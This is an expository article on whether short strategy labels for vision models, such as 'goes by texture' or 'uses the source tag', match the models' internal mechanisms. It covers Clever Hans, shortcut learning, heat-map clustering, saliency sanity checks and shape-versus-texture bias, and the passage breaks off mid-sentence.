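# Whether stated strategies explain the mechanisms that vision models actually use

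## What a strategy label claims about a vision model

A vision model is a computer program that takes in images and returns something about them, such as the name of the main object, a score or a sentence. Most current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the parameters) are learned from example images. Because no programmer wrote the procedure, people who study these models can't look it up, and they often sum up how a model solves its task with a strategy label, a short phrase such as "it recognises horses by the caption in the corner" or "it goes by texture". The mechanism is the internal computation that turns a given image into the model's output.

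Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that researchers can inspect every parameter of a network and every pixel of its training data, yet still struggle to understand its behaviour. A strategy label describes millions of parameters in a few words. Whether that description is accurate depends on what exactly someone means by the words.

### What the models take in and put out

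A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image classifier turns that grid into a score for each category on a fixed list (cow, camel, guitar). Its answer is the category with the highest score, and the output includes no reason for that answer.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how the convolutional network, for years the usual design for vision models, processes an image. Small filters slide across the image, and each one produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The network sets the negative values in these maps to zero, merges neighbouring values to shrink the maps, and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the process. Early layers respond to edges, lines and curves, later ones respond to more complex shapes, and the last layers convert these responses into a probability for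 each category. An internal feature is a unit or direction inside the network whose activity rises when some pattern is present. An edge filter is a simple example.

The vision transformer adapts a network designed for language. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and fed them to the network in place of words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and puts one extra item at the front of the sequence. In every layer each item can draw on all the others, so patches in opposite corners can affect each other from the first layer. The category scores come from the final state of the extra item. Convolutional networks are built to combine neighbouring pixels, whereas a vision transformer has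 to learn almost all spatial relations from data. Design affects which properties of an image a model picks up easily. For instance, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) observes that convolutions make it harder for a network to use an object's position in the frame.

A vision-language model handles images and text together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model and some link between them. Some vision-language models return only a score for how well an image and a text match. These can classify a photograph by comparing it with "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". Others answer questions in words, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a compact design for doing this. An encoder turns the image patches into lists of numbers, and a small network converts each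 list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches along with the question and produces the answer piece by piece.

If a user asks such a model how it recognised the camel, the model generates the reply by the same process as any other answer. It can therefore label its own strategy, but nothing in its design guarantees that the label accurately describes the computation that recognised the camel.

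### Clever Hans

A well-known case of a wrong strategy label is the claim that a horse called Hans could think. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, made the claim in the early 1900s, when he exhibited Hans tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. Hans also appeared to spell, read the calendar and recognise musical notes. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none.

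*Clever Hans* describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested what the horse Hans was responding to. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly after setting a problem, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the correct tap. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst then made the movements deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

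A cue is a visible property that could help with a task. In a photograph, it might be an outline, a texture, a background or a caption; for Hans, it was a head movement. Reliance is how much the output depends on a cue, and researchers measure it by changing the cue. Blinders removed Hans's cue and the deliberate stoop shifted it, and his answers changed accordingly both times. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention. With a vision model, researchers can intervene on the image or on the network's internal activity. Pfungst could only change what the horse saw. He established what Hans reacted to and estimated his reaction time at about 0.3 seconds, but he could not examine how the horse's brain turned what it saw into hoof taps.

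### Cows, camels and five unusual photographs

In machine learning, the horse's name now stands for models that use shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but is not what the task was meant to test. (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use the word for the whole decision rule that a model builds on such a cue.) What counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is a shortcut if the aim is to recognise the bird, but it is relevant evidence if the aim is to recognise the habitat. Some shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world, such as water birds spending time on water. Others arise from the way people collect the data, as when only the water-bird pictures carry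 a photographer's signature.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) contains the standard thought experiment. Most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so a network can do well in training by telling pastures from deserts. That network then fails on a picture of a cow on a beach, an example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018).

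In an invented example, a test set holds 100 photographs of cows and camels. In 95 of them, the animal stands against its usual background. Of the other five, three show a cow on a beach and two show a camel in a meadow. One classifier relies on the animal and misclassifies four photographs with usual backgrounds in which the animal is tiny or half hidden. Another classifier relies only on the background.

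| Invented classifier | Right on the 95 usual photographs | Right on the 5 unusual photographs | Accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the animal | 91 | 5 | 96% |
| Goes by the background | 95 | 0 | 95% |

The two classifiers' overall accuracy differs by a single photograph, and another sample of 100 could easily reverse their order. Without the unusual photographs, the background classifier would score 100% and the other just under 96%. On the five unusual photographs, the background classifier gets none right and the other gets all five. Five photographs is a small sample, but a classifier that guessed at random would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

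Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that when test images come from the same source as the training images, a good score cannot show whether a model uses the intended rule or a shortcut that works equally well on those images. They add that the problem is worse because people tend to assume that a system that does as well as humans at a task does it the same way.

One can also compare two classifiers image by image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann propose a measure called error consistency, which is high when two systems fail on the same images. Let c_obs be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and let p₁ and p₂ be their accuracies. If their errors were unrelated, the expected share would be

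c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In the invented example, both classifiers are right on 91 photographs and never wrong together, so c_obs is 0.91. Two unrelated classifiers with the same accuracies would agree about as often, since c_exp is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914. This makes κ about −0.05, or roughly zero, even though 0.91 looks like close agreement.

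Error consistency (κ) is informative only when both classifiers make errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ is undefined when both classifiers are perfect and zero when exactly one is, however accurate the other is. Comparing the strategies of models that make almost no errors on a test set therefore requires harder or more unusual images.

### Three claims in one phrase

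Suppose a researcher goes through the background classifier's answers and writes "it goes by the grass". She might mean that the model behaves as if it followed that strategy, that its output depends on grass, or that its internal computation detects grass and uses the result. These claims need different evidence.

The behavioural claim is the easiest to check. She works out in advance which answer a grass-based rule would give for each photograph, then compares those answers with the model's. The comparison has to include photographs for which rival rules give different answers, which in the example are the five unusual ones. The invented classifier passes because it labels the camels in the meadow as cows and the cows on the beach as camels. This result lets her predict the model's mistakes, but only on the kinds of photographs she has tried.

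It does not establish reliance on grass. A beach also differs from a pasture in having brighter light, a lower horizon and no fences, so a classifier that relied on brightness might give the same five answers. To support the reliance claim, she has to change only the grass, for example by putting sand under a cow in an otherwise unaltered photograph, and record how far the "cow" score falls over many such edits. She also needs a control in which she replaces the grass with different grass in the same way, because the visible seams of the edit might otherwise account for the drop.

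A model can rely on both the grass and the animal, and on each to a different degree. Much of the dispute over whether networks use shape or texture is about how to measure this reliance. For vision-language models, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* uses a cruder check. It pairs each test with a "blind" run, in which the same model gets the same question without the image. If removing the image never changes an answer, the check rules out every label that explains that answer by a visual cue.

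The mechanism claim goes further, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann illustrate this with two sorting procedures, Quicksort and Mergesort. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this within each group. Mergesort halves the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both give the same sorted list, so a person who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which procedure produced it. Similarly, one network might detect the fine texture of grass blades while another averages the amount of green in the lower half of the picture. Putting sand under the cow would lower the "cow" score in both.

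To support the mechanism claim, the researcher has to examine the network's internals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to identify internal components and demonstrate their causal role in the system's behaviour. For the grass label, she would look for an internal feature whose activity rises with grass, switch it off while the network processes an image of a cow in a pasture, and see whether the "cow" score falls. She could then raise the feature's activity for an image of a cow on a beach and see whether the score rises.

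Behavioural tests are still useful at this stage. Williams and colleagues object to treating them as inferior, because unusual cases and patterns of failure can point to a particular algorithm. A cow on a green carpet would help to distinguish the network that detects blade texture from the one that averages green. Timing can also distinguish the sorting procedures, since a simple version of Quicksort becomes very slow on a list that is already in order and Mergesort does not.

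The mechanism claim also needs more or less evidence depending on its wording. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts, and a coarse description can be as true as a detailed one. "It goes by the background" requires only that information about the background affects the output. "It finds the legs, counts them and then checks for a hump" specifies parts and an order, any of which could be wrong.

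Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues recommend that researchers not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. This is a sensible default, but saying that a model uses a shortcut is also a claim about the model. A researcher can be wrong that it identifies cows by the grass around them, just as they can be wrong that it recognises cows.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

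*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and the field has largely adopted these terms. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches how the model actually reached its output. It can be either one without the other. For example, the horse Clever Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and many observers took this as a sign of intelligence. Pfungst found that Hans tapped faster the further his questioner leaned forward, and that his owner, von Osten, leaned further when he expected a large number.

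An explanation can be true and still be unfaithful. A text generator attached to the background classifier might write "camel, because it has a hump" about a photograph that does show a hump. Humps do distinguish camels from cows, but the classifier would not have used the hump. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses this difference between good reasons for an answer and an account of how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

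Faithfulness also depends on which claim the explanation is supposed to support. A heat map scores each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the output. It may correctly mark the grass without showing what the network computes from it. Rabiza therefore treats such maps as a help in finding mechanisms and doubts that they explain a mechanism on their own.

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to use proxies for faithfulness because they cannot observe the decision process directly, and these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Two tests can therefore disagree about the same label even if neither is faulty. One way to reduce the uncertainty is to train a model on a cue that the researchers choose and plant, so that they know the right label in advance. They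 still have to change the cue to check that the trained model relies on it.

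## Grouping heat maps into named strategies

A heat map covers only one image, so it can't by itself establish a general claim such as "the classifier recognises horses by the caption in the corner". To reach such claims, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed heat maps for all the images in a category, sorted the maps into groups with an algorithm, and then inspected and named each group. Their horse example became a well-known case of a shortcut in a vision model, but it has also drawn a direct challenge, because a bright patch in a heat map may have little to do with what the model learned.

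### Sharing the score among the pixels

The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's score for a category and works backwards, layer by layer, dividing the score among the units that produced it until every pixel has a share. Let zᵢⱼ be what unit i contributed to unit j in the layer above, and let Rⱼ be the share that unit j has received. Unit i then receives

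Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Suppose a tiny network gives an image a "horse" score of 4, with internal features A and B contributing 3 and 1. Pixel p supplied 4 units of A's activity and pixel q supplied 2, so A's share of 3 splits into 2 for p and 1 for q. Pixel q supplied 1 unit of B's activity and pixel r supplied 3, so B's share of 1 splits into 0.25 for q and 0.75 for r. The pixel scores are therefore 2 for p, 1.25 for q and 0.75 for r, which add up to 4 again. In general, the pixel scores add up to f(x), the model's output for image x, so the total within a region shows how much of the output the method credits to that region.

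A gradient map, an older kind of heat map, measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead divide the output itself among the pixels, because they want to know what produced the score.

Many different sets of scores can add up to f(x), though. Contributions can be negative. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a unit with a share of 1, they receive scores of 5 and −4, and the scores grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling. One variant, the ε-rule, limits this growth by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes the total slightly inexact. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. The flat rule gives every input the same share whatever it contributed, and its scores still add up to f(x), so a correct total is no evidence that a map is faithful.

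### From maps to clusters

The grouping method, spectral relevance analysis, first reduces each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores in each cell. It then links each map to the few maps with the most similar grids. The result is a graph, with the maps as points and the links as lines between them. The next step is to find how many clusters the graph contains.

To group the maps, the method uses the matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 wherever two maps share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal of D gives the number of links each map has. The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a solution other than v = 0. L has one zero eigenvalue for each connected piece of the graph. Suppose there are four maps, with one link between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two clusters. Adding a link between maps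 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The graph is now in one piece, but the second eigenvalue is still small compared with the third. In real data, the number of eigenvalues near zero before a jump (an eigengap) suggests how many loosely connected clusters there are. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to one of them.

The output is a set of numbered clusters. A person then has to look at the images and heat maps in each cluster, decide what they have in common and put it into words. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the analysis summarises a classifier's strategies without any human interaction, but this is true only of the sorting.

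### Two labels for one tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried the method on two classifiers, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes the edges in many small patches of a greyscale image and pools these descriptions over the whole image and over fixed areas of it. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without, was 80.5 out of 100 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 for the network.

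In the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses, the group found four clusters and named four strategies:

- detect a horse and rider
- detect a source tag in portrait-format images
- detect wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detect a source tag in landscape-format images

The tag is a line of copyright text at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs, which come from one online collection. Apparently nobody had noticed it in the years the dataset had served as a benchmark.

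Two of these four labels name the same cue because the method compares heat maps cell by cell and can put the same tag into different clusters when it falls in different cells. For example, a tag 150 pixels wide (an invented figure) covers 6 of the 20 columns in a photograph 500 pixels wide, but 8 in one 375 pixels wide. Two different cues in the same corner could likewise end up in one cluster. The network's heat maps for horses formed a single cluster, but that doesn't establish a single strategy, because maps that follow the animals around the frame have no fixed layout for the method to detect.

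To check the tag label, the group edited photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer became "horse". These edits are interventions, like the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's blinders, and they support the claim that the Fisher vector classifier relies on the tag even if the heat maps are unreliable.

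The evidence for the hurdle label is weaker. Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in photographs without them. The group concluded from the heat maps that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, and that the network used the horse and the rider's knees. But photographs with hurdles tend to show horses from the front in mid-jump, so the hurdle and the pose occur together. Erasing the hurdle and leaving the horse would separate their effects.

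### Blue borders around aeroplanes

The group already knew about the tag from inspecting heat maps by hand. The clusters also led them to another cue, this one used by the neural network, that they had missed when they manually inspected all 20 categories.

The network accepts only square images, so the group had padded each photograph to a square by repeating its border pixels, a common practice. In pictures of aeroplanes in flight, this padding is mostly plain blue. The heat maps for one small cluster of aeroplane pictures were brightest along the top and bottom edges.

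Lapuschkin and colleagues then compared six ways of making the pictures square: repeating the border pixels as before, mirroring the picture, cropping it, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random flat colour or random noise. For aeroplane pictures, every alternative to repeated border pixels lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Noise lowered it most, a random flat colour less, and sky blue less still. When they repeated the test on about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes, a suitable flat colour raised the "aeroplane" score, and raised it more when the strips were at the top and bottom than at the sides.

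The heat maps highlighted the edge of the image. This experiment confirmed that the edge mattered, and the six fillings showed that the relevant features were a lack of structure together with a sky-like colour. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it recognises aeroplanes by the border.

### A thousand categories

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 categories, but the usual ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. For datasets of that size, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) added a score that ranks categories by how cleanly their heat maps separate into clusters. The score compares the spread between cluster centres with the spread inside the clusters, averaged over several clusterings.

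Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-ranked categories, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by hand. A high score was a good indicator of a suspicious cue, but a low score did not rule one out. The most distinct cluster was not always the suspicious one. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters appeared to show ordinary swimming trunks, and a cluster of bare male torsos came third. They conclude that a person still has to make the final decision.

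They also tested the method with a planted cue. For each handwritten digit from 0 to 9, they coloured about a fifth of its images and trained a network on the result. To find out whether the network had learned the colour, they coloured every test image. The method detected most of the colours that the networks had learned, but it missed the one for the digit 8. That network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its heat maps did not separate into distinct groups.

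The opposite happened with garbage trucks. A watermark stood out in a distinct cluster of heat maps, but when the researchers pasted it onto every test image, the model's accuracy hardly changed. The same test with a jigsaw-puzzle pattern made the accuracy collapse. Accuracy is a coarse measure, and the watermark may well raise the "garbage truck" score slightly without changing the model's answers on other images. Still, anyone who had concluded from the heat maps that the model "goes by the watermark" would have overstated how much it relies on the watermark.

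### Watermarks that light up anyway

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ask whether heat maps of this kind respond at all to what a model has learned. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to predict the answer. In the second, half of each group had the watermark, so it predicted nothing. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

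The figures below give the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, where guessing would give 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on: half of each | Tested on: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

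The networks in the top row relied on the watermark. They did best when it was informative and lost 13 points when it was not. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each group performed about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made heat maps with five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation with the ε-rule and with the αβ-rule. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 for pictures without the watermark and around 2 for pictures with it, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% or 3%. The ratio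 was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark before. A simple edge filter, which uses no model, also highlighted the watermark.

A further test reversed the way the pixels encode brightness, so that dark areas had the high numbers. The pictures were the same, and the networks learned to classify them just as well. With Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the watermark now received less importance than the same area without it. With deconvolution and the αβ-rule, it still received more. The ε-rule and the αβ-rule are both versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, but they gave opposite results for the same watermark.

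Clark and colleagues apply this objection to the horse tag. In their view, the bright tag and the classifier's reliance on it coincided by chance, and the heat map would have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had not relied on it. This is a serious objection to the heat map as evidence. It does not undo the finding that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, since that finding rests on cutting the tag out and pasting it onto a car.

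In the 2019 study, the neural network was given the same tagged horse photographs as the Fisher vector classifier, but its heat maps did not highlight the tags. The tags' conspicuousness alone would not predict this difference. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the study used the ε-rule and the flat rule for the Fisher vector classifier and the αβ-rule for the network.

The 2026 experiment also has limits. It covers one type of convolutional network, uses the heat-map methods at their default settings, and still found a small effect of training. A heat map that highlights a watermark may also be correct, since the table shows that watermarks affected the outputs even of networks trained without them. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the heat map that these networks had learned a shortcut.

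### Random parameters and planted cues

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already raised doubts about heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should change as the learning disappears. Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map throughout.

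Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the scores' signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map. This matters for the watermark experiment because Clark and colleagues dropped the signs before computing their ratio. If training had changed only whether the watermark counted for or against the answer, their measure could not have detected it.

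Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had no real connection between image and label to learn. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, so a person looking at that map would have had no reason to suspect that the labels had been shuffled.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has also had trouble with the random-parameter test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the method's maps kept the structure of a bird after several rounds of randomisation, while maps from a modified version lost much of it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer design, a vision transformer, and reports that the model's maps changed greatly when its parameters were random. Passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the model's parameters, so the maps could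 still highlight the wrong region.

A stricter test needs a model that relies on a cue the researchers already know. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, designed a dataset and models so that some features mattered more than others, and found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that planting a cue does not force a model to use it. If the original picture also predicts the answer, the model may ignore the planted cue, and a heat map would then be correct not to highlight it.

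To solve this, they first reassigned the labels of photographs of two similar bird species at random. They then altered only the pictures with one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue, so that nothing except the alteration predicted the label. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70% reached an accuracy above 95%, which is practically impossible without using the alteration. A faithful heat map should therefore have placed almost all of its importance inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tried did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP placed 69% of the importance there on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

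Even 69% may be too high. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted cues make heat maps look better than they are, because the maps tend to highlight conspicuous places whether or not the model relies on them. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic test cases, which give researchers more control but look less like real photographs.

### Where, and what

Supporters of heat maps can reply that the map should only be a first step. In the work of Lapuschkin and of Anders, researchers use the map to form a hypothesis and then test it by editing the image, so false alarms do little harm. For example, the garbage-truck watermark looked important, but when the researchers pasted it everywhere, the accuracy figures showed that it mattered less than it had seemed to.

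The reply is convincing about false alarms but less so about misses. As Zhou and colleagues point out, someone who already suspects a watermark can compare pictures with and without it. Heat maps are most useful for cues that nobody has thought of, as in the aeroplane case. If they respond mainly to conspicuous things, they will reveal bright tags but miss faint cues.

Some cues also have no location for a heat map to mark. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a picture's colour profile, its scale and the absence of a feature. Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller worked on both this paper and the 2019 study. The paper's method starts from edited images instead of heat maps. A generative model alters a photograph until the classifier's answer changes, and a "teacher", who may be a person,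 judges whether the edit changed the feature that ought to matter. With a classifier for blond hair, an edit meant to turn a blond woman into a non-blond one sometimes produces a blond man. The classifier's answer has changed although the hair is still blond, so it must have been using something related to gender.

Even a perfectly faithful heat map gives only a number for each location. The bright patch in the corner of the heat maps for the horse pictures could reflect the letters, a pale strip or a row of sharp edges. The Fisher vector classifier worked from edge patterns in a greyscale image, and its design gave it no way to read a copyright notice. "Source tag" is a person's name for whatever it detected there. Cutting out the tag doesn't show which property mattered, because it removes all of them at once. To separate them, one would have to replace the tag with different text, or with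 a blank strip of the same brightness, much like the six fillings used for the aeroplanes.

Sometimes no name is available for a network's strategy. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked small photographs pixel by pixel to find the smallest set of pixels on which a network would still give its answer with at least 99% confidence. On average, less than 5% of the image was enough. These scattered pixels look like nonsense to a person, but they contain real information, because new networks trained only on such pixels classified test images almost as well as networks trained on whole images. The pixels were also specific to the network. One network was right on 94.8% of the pictures reduced to its own best 5% of pixels, while a second network of the same design was right on 25.8% of them.

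## Naming a strategy by the cue a model follows: shape or texture

Researchers can choose two cues in advance and build images in which the cues indicate different answers, so that they don't have to guess which property of a highlighted region mattered. The best-known strategy label, "texture-biased", came from such a test. Other groups have since tested the label with new images, scores and edits, and they disagree about whether it is true. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing preference with reliance. Preference is the cue a model follows when two cues conflict, while reliance is how much the output depends on a cue.

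### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs) and people on "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat's silhouette filled with cracked grey elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans, and the outline of an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces. People answered "cat", "bear" and "airplane" almost every time, while the four networks tested tended to answer "elephant", "can" and "clock".

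The group made the images with neural style transfer. This technique alters a picture until a separate network's internal features respond to it in two prescribed ways. Their activity at each position has to resemble their activity for the shape picture, and certain overall statistics have to match those of the texture picture. The usual statistics form a Gram matrix, with entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢₚ Fⱼₚ,

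where Fᵢₚ is the activity of internal feature i at position p. Suppose one feature has activities 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another has 3, 1 and 0. Their entry is 1×3 + 0×1 + 2×0 = 3, and it stays 3 if the three positions change places. The matrix therefore discards where things are but keeps which features respond together. If one feature responds to circles and the other to tick marks, their entry is large for a picture of a clock.

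The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of images for which the model names the shape category and nₜ the number for which it names the texture category. A score near 1 means that the model nearly always sides with the shape.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, which they called the texture hypothesis, that textures matter more than global shapes when CNNs recognise objects. They noted that even a network limited to small local patches does well on ImageNet, so texture could in principle be enough. But the hypothesis is about which cue CNNs rely on in ordinary photographs, where a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, while the cue-conflict images measure which cue they prefer when shape and texture disagree. A network could use both cues equally in ordinary photographs and still classify by texture whenever the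 two conflict.

### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is calculated only from images for which the model names either the shape category or the texture category. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. A model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% also scores 0.8, although the first model names either category in only 10% of images.

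Real measurements can have the same problem. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that, on conflict images with only an object's outer contour, five leading networks were right about the shape in 35% of trials and about the texture in 27%. People were right in 87% and 56%. The texture share is 27/62, or 44%, for the networks and 56/143, or 39%, for people. These shares are close together, while the accuracies on shape are 52 points apart. (The experimenters told the participants which cue to name, so the human share measures what people can recognise and says little about their preference.)

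The score can also rise because a model is getting worse. Kim and colleagues compressed a family of convolutional networks by storing their numbers with fewer bits, from 32 down to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, yet their shape preference on the cue-conflict images increased. On a benchmark the group built to measure the two cues separately, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

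The answer options also affect the measured shape bias. Most ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 categories, but cue-conflict tests usually count only a small preselected set and take the best-scoring category within it. If a model's first three choices are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not in the set, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that accuracy across many CNNs averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all categories allowed, and 20% and 30% with the restricted set. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 0.16 and 0.40 for the same networks and images. Guessing probably contributes to the difference, because a network that recognises neither cue but has to pick from a short list will choose the shape category about as often as the texture category, which pulls the score towards 0.5. The short list makes the task more alike for people and networks, since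 the human participants also chose from 16 categories, but it makes the networks appear to recognise one of the cues more often than they do.

### Clock faces as texture

An aeroplane filled with clock faces contains many small round objects with hands and numerals, so a network that answers "clock" may well be recognising the shape of a clock face. This is a texture decision only if texture is defined as whatever style transfer copies from the second picture.

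Kim and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's two cues are what their names suggest. For each category, they compared the networks' accuracy on the cue-conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the "shape" cue correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings and not with accuracy on silhouettes, so the cue represents local contours better than whole outlines. Accuracy on the "texture" cue also correlated with accuracy on the shape-only images, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

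They also asked 88 people to name the cues and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency and is 1 when everyone agrees. On the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree that a texture comes from a bear, it is hard to interpret a network's failure to classify the image as a bear, or to fault people for choosing the shape.

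Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add two objections. First, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contains more texture than shape. Second, people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, so someone unsure how to classify a cat with elephant skin would have seen a cat-shaped button. Both details favour the reported result, in which networks tended towards texture and people towards shape, though neither study establishes by how much.

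### Pictures with a single cue

Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, that presents each cue as purely as they could. They define texture as a pattern that repeats at different patch sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, including the silhouette and distinctive parts. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000, about five times as many as the original benchmark. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. CNNs trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shape cues and 63% of the texture cues, with all categories allowed as answers.

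The new score uses the rank r of the correct category in the model's full list of answers:

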